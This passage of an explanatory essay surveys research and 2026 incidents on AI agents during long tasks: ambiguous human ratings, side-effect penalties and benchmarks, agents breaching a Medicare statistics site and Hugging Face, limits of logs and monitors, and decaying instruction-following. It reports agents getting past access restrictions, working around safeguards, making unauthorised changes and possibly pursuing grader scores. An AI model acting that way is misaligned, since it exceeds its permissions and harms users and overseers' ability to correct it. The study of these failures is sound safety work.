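In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human feedback and asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The models became better at convincing people that an answer was right without becoming better at the tasks.

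### When knowing the rater's beliefs isn't enough

A developer who knows what raters can't see might try to correct for it by looking for a G that explains the ratings, given what the raters believe.

This can fail even if the developer describes those beliefs perfectly. Suppose that a hosting job ends with no alerts, either because the alarms were on and nothing failed or because the agent had switched them off. The rater thinks the first explanation is 80 per cent likely and values such jobs at 0.6 on average. If x is the value of a job with the alarms on and y the value of one with them off, all the developer learns is that

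0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6

The answer could be x = 0.7 and y = 0.2, in which case the agent should leave the alarms alone, or x = 0.5 and y = 1, in which case it should switch them off every time. More ratings of the same kind can't show which answer is correct.

In general, a developer can't distinguish G from G + G′ if G′ averages to zero under the rater's beliefs for every possible observation. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the *ambiguity* and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ, where ker B contains every G′ that meets this condition and im Γ contains every G′ that could come from adding up rewards for the individual situations in a run. If only zero is in both, the ratings determine G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which agent is best.

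Letting raters occasionally see the hidden part can reduce the ambiguity. In the alarm example, if an engineer inspected the alarm settings on a few jobs, the developer would learn y directly and could solve the equation for x. The engineer needn't inspect every job, as long as their values for the inspected jobs also apply to the others.

In a small test with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF missed the best behaviour in all four settings. A version that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes to luck. They also prove that, when there is no ambiguity, small errors in describing the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred G. This method needs a model of the rater's beliefs, but nobody holds a belief about every possible state of a server, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what people expect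 about the few features they care about. In 2025 Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed using a language model's internal representations to imitate raters' beliefs. Simulated hindsight instead changes the rater's beliefs by showing them a likely outcome.

### Penalising side effects

An older proposal is meant to discourage side effects without relying on a rater to find them. The developer subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward based on how much each action changes the environment. Almost every useful action changes something, so the difficulty is deciding which changes to penalize.

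In *attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli published in 2020, the penalty depends on how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve other goals. The reward becomes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · (the sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|) / (the sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅))

R(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i(s, a) measures how well the agent could still pursue auxiliary goal i after the action. The developer sets λ, the weight given to changes.

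For the hosting agent, the auxiliary goals might be to restore old orders, serve pages quickly and return the database to its original machine. Suppose each has a Q of 10 if the agent does nothing, and moving the backups lowers the Q for restoring orders to 4. The change is 6 out of a total of 30, or 0.2. With λ = 2, the penalty is 0.4. If the reward for the savings is only 0.3, the move scores −0.1 overall, and the agent does better by leaving the backups in place.

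The formula uses absolute values, so it penalizes the agent as much for gaining abilities as for losing them. This discourages the agent from picking up an administrator's password, which would let it do much more. It also discourages improvements that the owner would welcome, such as more reliable backups.

The penalty also needs a *baseline*, the situation the developer compares the result with. If the baseline were the shop on the day the job began, the agent would be penalised for the autumn rush, which it didn't cause, and would have a reason to stop the owner from adding products. The developer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the agent had never started. But an agent that had cut the bill could then reduce its penalty by wasting the savings, since that would bring the shop's finances back towards the baseline.

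Turner and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. But once the agent has damaged the backups, the damage is part of the baseline, so leaving them damaged adds no further penalty, while repairing them counts as a change.

Even with a good baseline, the penalty works only if the change affects one of the Q values. The agent thought that the servers speeding up pages abroad were idle, so it would have predicted that turning them off would not slow any pages, and it would have received no penalty. With this method, nobody has to observe the harm later, but the agent or its developer must be able to predict it. Turner and colleagues first tested the idea in small grid worlds, and later work extended it to a larger game. Estimating what an agent can still do is much easier in those settings than it would be for a company's servers.

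### Counting what else an agent did

A developer can also list in advance what an agent may change and have a program flag any other change. *AppWorld*, the set of everyday app tasks used to test CANOPY, includes checks for unexpected changes. Newer benchmarks mainly measure such side effects.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, which has 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a set of permitted changes, and a program replays the agent's successful changes and flags any outside the set. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on an internal ticket about it. Eleven models attempted each task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

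The models reached the goal in 89.2 per cent of runs and made an unauthorised change in 15.2 per cent. Of the runs that reached the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. That figure includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks had no goal to miss, so every run on them counted as reaching it. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 per cent of the runs that reached the goal included an unauthorised change, which is a better estimate of how often an agent did what its user asked and something else as well.

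Ambiguity had the largest effect. On the ambiguous tasks, models made a change without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs, although their instructions told them to ask. Unauthorised changes were also about twice as common when the item to be changed was connected to others, such as one meeting in a recurring series, as when it stood alone or the main complication was an outside recipient. Models that reached a similar share of goals differed widely in how often they made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached 87.6 per cent of goals and made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.4 reached 88.1 per cent and made them in 7.5 per cent.

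A policy of confirming changes first reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 per cent for three models, but also reduced goals reached by 13 to 17 points. This supports Herd's idea that an agent should check with its principal, and also shows why a developer who measures only task success might drop the policy.

SABench measures whether changes were permitted, so it can flag a harmless but unnecessary comment on a ticket and miss a permitted change that does a lot of damage. Three people reviewed a sample of the flagged changes. They had a clear majority view on 78, and it matched the program's result on 72 of those. They couldn't agree among themselves on some others.

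*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for actual damage in programming tasks. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script again must not add the same lines a second time. One agent met this requirement by emptying the first file, which the user had not asked it to change. The original test passed because the merged file was correct.

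Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.1 per cent of the 150 tasks, but they managed only 37.0 per cent of the time to do so without causing the particular harm that the task tests for. Agents in ordinary use may cause harm at a different rate, because Chen and colleagues selected for tasks that led to harm. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until a weaker agent completed the task and caused harm. The same two models then rated the results, and the researchers kept the 150 with the highest ratings. When people reviewed 25 of these, they judged 21 valid, so roughly one task in six may be flawed.

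During the search for these tasks, a single change of wording led to harm in 16 to 21 per cent of attempts, depending on which model did the rewording. The changes usually left something unspecified or gave the agent more discretion, as people often do when they delegate a long job, and never included a request for the harm.

These programs can score a run as soon as it ends, so a developer could use them as training measurements. But somebody must first think of the harm or list the permitted changes. *VeriHarm-Bench* checks for one harm per task, and only in the final state, so it misses a permission that the agent loosened and later restored. SABench would catch that change because it examines every successful action. Neither could detect customers leaving months later, and both use much shorter tasks than a three-week job.

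### Event, discovery and disclosure

Outside benchmarks, nobody plants the harm in advance. Several incidents in 2026 show how long developers can take to find out what their own agents have done. For each incident, it helps to separate the dates when it happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer told others. Feedback delay ends at discovery, because the developer can then correct the agent, but a delay in disclosure still matters to the people affected.

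Services Australia, a government agency, runs a public website with statistics about Medicare, the national health scheme. In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model was looking for how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It had trouble finding the figures and gained access to non-public parts of the service. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

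Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* dates the first access to 18 June. OpenAI discovered the access in August and emailed the agency's public mailbox on 10 September. The agency reported it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre five days later. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

The attack on Hugging Face, which took place between 11 and 13 July, became known much sooner. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (James, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI informed Hugging Face about ten days after the attack.

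| | Medicare statistics site | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | from 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Developer's discovery | mid-August | 20 July |
| Developer's notice to the organisation affected | 10 September | about 21 July |
| Developer's detailed public account | 28 September | 26 August |

One likely reason for the difference is that Hugging Face noticed the attack itself. OpenAI found the access to the Medicare site only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted it to review older training and evaluation activity. If no company had noticed an attack by the agents, the June access might have stayed unknown for much longer. In the meantime, a grader that scored the Medicare run only on whether it found the right spending figure would not have penalized the access.

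The slow email is a separate failure. OpenAI had known about the access for several weeks by then, so the delay reflects how the company handled incidents, not difficulty in detecting this one. Some delay is also deliberate, because OpenAI's framework for reporting misbehaviour puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons, according to Tom's Hardware.

Before the Hugging Face attack, people had also observed the agents' actions without realising where they would lead. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an OpenAI team noticed by 26 May that models under test had reached the open internet. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour behind the attack emerged more than two months beforehand. In its technical report, OpenAI also lists an outage that its agents caused in early July. OpenAI accepts that some of these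 signs could have led to an earlier response. The agents carried out much of the attack within 13 hours, and an unreleased model trained to be unusually persistent was responsible for most of it.

Other developers have reported similar cases. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some dating back to April. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

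### What known cases can't reveal

These incidents show that a developer can go two months without noticing that its agent has entered a government system. Nobody knows how often this happens, because undiscovered cases can't be counted. Known cases are also hard to count. OpenAI's review found activity involving three other Australian organisations, and in one of those cases, according to IT-Online, it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible.

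The known delays are also biased toward short ones, because a case that takes three years to discover can't appear in a list made after three months. An average delay calculated from the incidents of 2026 is likely to rise as more of them are discovered.

To estimate a rate, researchers need to carefully examine every run in a known set. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, examined 122 runs in August 2026. A rate from such a set applies only to test conditions, which may differ from ordinary use in the tasks, the safeguards and how closely people watch. A set this small can also miss rare events. If something happens in 1 per cent of runs, there is a 29 per cent chance that 122 independent runs contain no example of it (0.99^122). If it happens in one run in a thousand, the chance is 89 per cent.

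Two independent reviews of the same runs could give a rough estimate of how many incidents both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams found 25, so both missed about five. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same kind of incident, which is likely if they search for the same warning signs.

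### What a log leaves out

People less worried about this can reply that agents leave far better records than human workers do. A contractor who moved a shop's backups might not remember which commands they typed, but a developer can store every command an agent issues, along with much of the text it produced while deciding what to do. Someone who discovers a problem years later can then search every stored run for the same action.

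The incidents support this reply. In August, OpenAI was able to find and reconstruct what a model had done in June. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, according to The Record. With such records, a developer may discover later a consequence that nobody saw at the time, and can then use it to correct a later model.

However, somebody has to read the records of what the agents did. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, its security team tried to analyse the events with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked part of the work. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and their analysis still ran to 91 pages. A developer with a hundred thousand runs will have to leave most of the reading to programs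 or other models, which check for problems that someone has specified. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare access, but it designed that monitoring after learning what such access looks like.

An agent with enough access could also alter or delete the log. A developer can make this harder by storing the log where the agent can't write to it. That protects the record of the agent's commands, but not the other records needed to judge what those commands did, such as the shop's error reports.

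A log of an agent's actions doesn't record most of their consequences. An engineer who reads the hosting agent's log can see that it moved the backups, but needs a trial restore to learn that half of the orders are missing. The log also records when the agent turned off servers it had classified as idle, but not that customers left afterwards.

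## Whether models keep following instructions as runs get longer

Researchers can tell from a log whether an agent obeyed an explicit limit, such as "do not change anything about the backups without asking me". They can therefore measure how well agents follow such instructions during long runs, which is relevant to Ngo's hope that instruction-following learned on short tasks will generalize to long ones.

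### A model built for very long runs

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) is the most direct account by a developer. It describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had earlier disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed.

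In one case the model was working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the chat service the company uses internally. The model instead followed the contest's instructions to open a pull request on GitHub, after spending an hour getting past restrictions meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but the result could not be made private again because other contestants had already seen the method. Six successive record entries cite it.

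In another case, the model found that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions, and it tried to obtain them. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around a safeguard.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs, and says that training them to remember produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. It then added a monitor, replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, and restored limited access. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, including a case in which the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines.

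The post contains almost no numbers. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs it examined, how often the model failed, how quickly its memory for instructions declined, how much the training helped, or what share of misbehaviour the monitor catches. OpenAI changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell which changes mattered. It also warns that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour when a run is replayed. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access, but that covers one limited deployment.

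### Acceptable steps, unacceptable sequences

OpenAI's general point is that actions that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. Suppose the hosting agent copies the shop's order records to a temporary folder on Monday before moving the database, which is a normal precaution. On Thursday it gives an outside contractor access to that folder because some error logs are stored there too. An engineer who looked at each action separately might approve both, but together they give the contractor access to customers' addresses.

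This weakens the claim that people can check a long task as many short ones. An engineer who remembered Monday's copy would object on Thursday, so a reviewer can still judge one action at a time, but only if they know what came before. The checks are no longer short. Reading each command of a 300-command job once takes 300 readings, but rereading the whole job so far before judging each new command takes 1 + 2 + … + 300 = 45,150. A reviewer can work from notes instead, as long as the notes mention the temporary folder. Step approval also requires knowing what came before, since an overseer who has lost track of the job can't tell where the next action leads.

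OpenAI's monitor checks the run in progress for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a limit set by the user. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. Someone can then correct the agent during the run instead of weeks afterwards. The monitor sometimes interrupts needlessly, though OpenAI says it has been reducing these interruptions since a deliberately cautious first version. Such a monitor might catch the problem with the shared folder. It would probably miss the slow pages abroad, because turning off servers that seem idle doesn't look like an attempt to bypass a boundary or limit.

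### One violation in a thousand steps

Even a very reliable agent is likely to break an instruction somewhere in a long enough run. If each step respects the instruction with probability 0.999, and the steps are independent, the chance that all 1,000 steps do so is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37 per cent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps H at which the chance of a faultless run falls to s, if each step succeeds with probability p:

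H = ln s / ln p

With p = 0.999, the chance falls to one half after about 693 steps. With p = 0.9999, it takes about 6,931 steps, so an improvement that looks tiny in a short test allows runs ten times as long.

The formula assumes that reliability stays constant during a run and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use it only as an illustration, and their experiments contradict the first assumption for many models. They gave each model a list of common words, each paired with a number. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models they tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

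Earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier turns, models did worse at turn 100. Making the models larger didn't solve this, but letting them reason before answering did. In a separate test, they measured how many steps a reasoning model could carry out in one turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have since replaced all of these. Adding up numbers also tests only whether a model can carry out an instruction, not whether it will obey one that hinders its task.

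For an agent that must respect a limit, the 37 per cent figure could be too high or too low. It is too high if the developer measured the per-step reliability of 0.999 early in the run and reliability then falls. If reliability is 0.999 for the first 500 steps and 0.995 for the other 500, only about 5 per cent of runs contain no violation. A more extreme case is an agent that loses track of the rule altogether, which puts every later step at risk.

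The figure is too low if violations cluster. If a tenth of the runs contain ten violations each and the rest contain none, the average is still one violation per 1,000 steps, but 90 per cent of runs are clean. Some clustering is likely, since most commands in a hosting job don't touch the backups and so can't break a rule about them. In principle, the same average could also mean that no runs are clean, if every run contains exactly one violation, or that 99.9 per cent are clean, if the model breaks the rule at every step of one run in a thousand. A developer who wants to know how often a whole job goes well therefore has to test whole jobs.

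### Holding on to a goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents keep their original goal. They put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with a goal such as minimising the emissions of the companies it held. The agent received emails and news stories urging it to care about profits, but none ordered it to change its goal. In another version, the agent had to pursue profits for up to 64 simulated quarters and then return to cutting emissions. The researchers ran each setting with 20 random seeds. Their main score compares the agent's investments with those it made without pressure. If an agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission companies without pressure but only 60 per cent under pressure, its drift score is 0.2.

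When the prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced drift scores between 0.25 and 0.93. A more emphatic prompt reduced the scores for every model. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profits for just 16 quarters, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned almost perfectly to its original goal after 64 quarters, which took more than 90,000 tokens. Agents were also worse at selling the old holdings than at not buying more of them.

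When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking period with meaningless text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so distance from the instruction doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the drift. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of behaviour in their own record, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

Developers have replaced all four models in that study, which also included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Apart from minor fluctuations, these models showed no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. This is an improvement, although newer models have since replaced most of this generation too.

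Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Several continued in the wrong direction, and some identified the correct goal but still failed to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. An agent on a three-week job is in a similar position whenever it resumes another agent's half-finished work. The researchers also ran a version in a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of inheriting a bad record depended heavily on the setting.

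### Forgetting

An agent uses its goal at almost every step, but it may not need a side condition for days, and it may have lost that condition by then. Agents on long tasks usually have to replace the full record with a summary, a step called *compaction*. Anything the summary leaves out is lost unless it is also stored elsewhere.

Most tests of whether models keep following instructions are far shorter than a real long job, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks that can keep an agent busy for hours. In one of its benchmarks, the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The first message sets three rules: the agent must not copy the original, use the internet, or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary of the run left out about one of these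 rules, and by the tenth summary about two were missing.

Compacting more often had no measurable effect on test scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so an end-of-task check would not have revealed a problem. The agent can reread its files to see what it has built, but it can't reread what it must not do unless someone has written the rules into a file. In records of real users' coding sessions, Salle and colleagues found that summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone roughly six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. The part of the study about rules used only two programs, and its models, which also included GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer their developers' newest.

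In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary omitted the rule (37 per cent), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary included it (8 per cent).

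To test why agents overstep their limits, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) changed only the summary they were given. Agents never overstepped when they had the full record or a summary that kept the limits, but did so 87 per cent of the time when the summary omitted them. If lost text is the problem, a fairly simple remedy is to copy users' standing rules into a separate list and attach it to each summary. When Wang and colleagues did this, it preserved more than 90 per cent of the rules, compared with an average of 17 per cent for ordinary summaries.

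Models can also stop following a rule that is still in their context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave 12 models formatting rules and tested them in conversations of up to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73 per cent of the time at turn 5 and 33 per cent at turn 16, but it always included an incident number that the rules required. One model, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline. Repeating the rules early enough restored compliance. *Governance Decay* (2026) describes a similar decline but attributes it to compaction deleting the rules, whereas Gamage attributes it to the growing amount of other text competing for the model's attention. Both can happen, but models may not stop obeying a ban on leaking passwords as quickly as a ban on bullet points.

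Asking a model to repeat its instructions won't reliably reveal whether it is still following them. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) studied conversations of 3 to 12 turns and found that in 88.6 per cent of failures the model could still state the rule it was breaking. Average performance across seven models fell only from 90.9 to 90.0 per cent as conversations got longer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than the rest.

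### A conflict between the rule and the goal

OpenAI's Slack case looks less like forgetting, because the model had two contradictory instructions. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), from NAVER AI Lab, tests what agents do when they can't finish a job without breaking a rule. It has 97 scenarios set in seven invented organisations. In one, the user wants a payment made, but the payment still lacks a required second signature. Twelve open models attempted the scenarios with and without added persistence, meaning instructions to keep going until the job was done and up to six prompts to resume if the agent stopped.

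| Where the agent found the rule | Violations without added persistence | Violations with added persistence |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

Forgetting explains very little of this. In 98.3 per cent of the document violations with added persistence, the rule had appeared on screen before the agent first used one of the organisation's tools. In 87 of a sample of 98 such violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. Length was not the main cause either, since half of the additional violations happened before any prompt to resume. Persistence raised the median number of tool calls from 22 to 41, but that is still a short run compared with a three-week job.

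With added persistence, GLM 5.3 broke document rules in 1.0 per cent of tasks and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7 per cent. Both had the same rules and instructions, so the difference must come largely from how their developers trained them.

*MTAC-IFBench* (2026), another benchmark, seems to suggest the opposite. It reports that, over successive turns, coding agents followed rules in a project's policy file better than rules in users' messages. This is probably because an agent can reread a file, and because most rules about coding style don't prevent it from finishing its task. Putting a rule in a file helps the agent remember it but doesn't make the agent prioritize it over the user's goal.

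When instructions conflict, the remedy is to tell the agent which one takes priority and to accept unfinished work when the rules require it. Asking the agent questions also helps. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used three tasks that agents couldn't complete within the rules, and found that persistence raised violations from 29.2 to 58.3 per cent across four models. For the three open models among them, the rate was 68.8 per cent when the agent worked alone and 65.3 per cent when a simulated user kept saying that they trusted it. The rate was 41.7 per cent when the user instead asked why the agent was confident in what it had just done, although the question gave no hint about the rule. This supports Herd's proposal for regular checks, except that here the user asks the questions.

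### Pursuing the score

A third possibility, which Christiano raised, is that the model pursues a high score and follows instructions only as far as they affect that score. The attempt to obtain other systems' solutions fits this explanation, but it also fits a conflict between solving the problem and staying within limits. The model's openness about the attempt doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model pursuing a good rating from the user would have had a reason to keep quiet, but one pursuing a good score from a program would not.

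None of these studies varied whether a grader would notice a violation, so they can't distinguish breaking rules to score well from breaking them out of a strong commitment to the user's goal. An experiment could give an agent two similar rules and tell it that the grader checks only one. Both rules would appear in every summary, and the agent could finish the job without breaking either. If it kept breaking only the unchecked rule, neither forgetting nor a conflict between the rule and the job would explain why.

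| Explanation | When violations should happen | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | More often after each summary, less often after a reminder | Storing rules separately, repeating them, training models to remember them |
| Conflict | Soon after reading the rule, if the goal is impossible without breaking it | Saying which instruction wins, accepting unfinished work, asking for reasons |
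| Pursuit of the score | Where graders don't look, even if the agent remembers the rule and could finish within it | Correcting what training rewards |

OpenAI reported that memory training helped, which suggests that forgetting caused some of its model's failures. But the training might also have improved a model that optimized for high scores, by teaching it which instructions the new tests covered.

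The reason an agent stops following instructions also affects how a developer should use a whole-run monitor. If the agent forgets its instructions, the developer can safely train it on the monitor's alerts, which would teach it to keep them in mind. If the agent is pursuing high scores, the same training faces Christiano's problem with tampering that is discovered late, and the developer would do better to use the monitor only to measure the agent's behavior in deployment.
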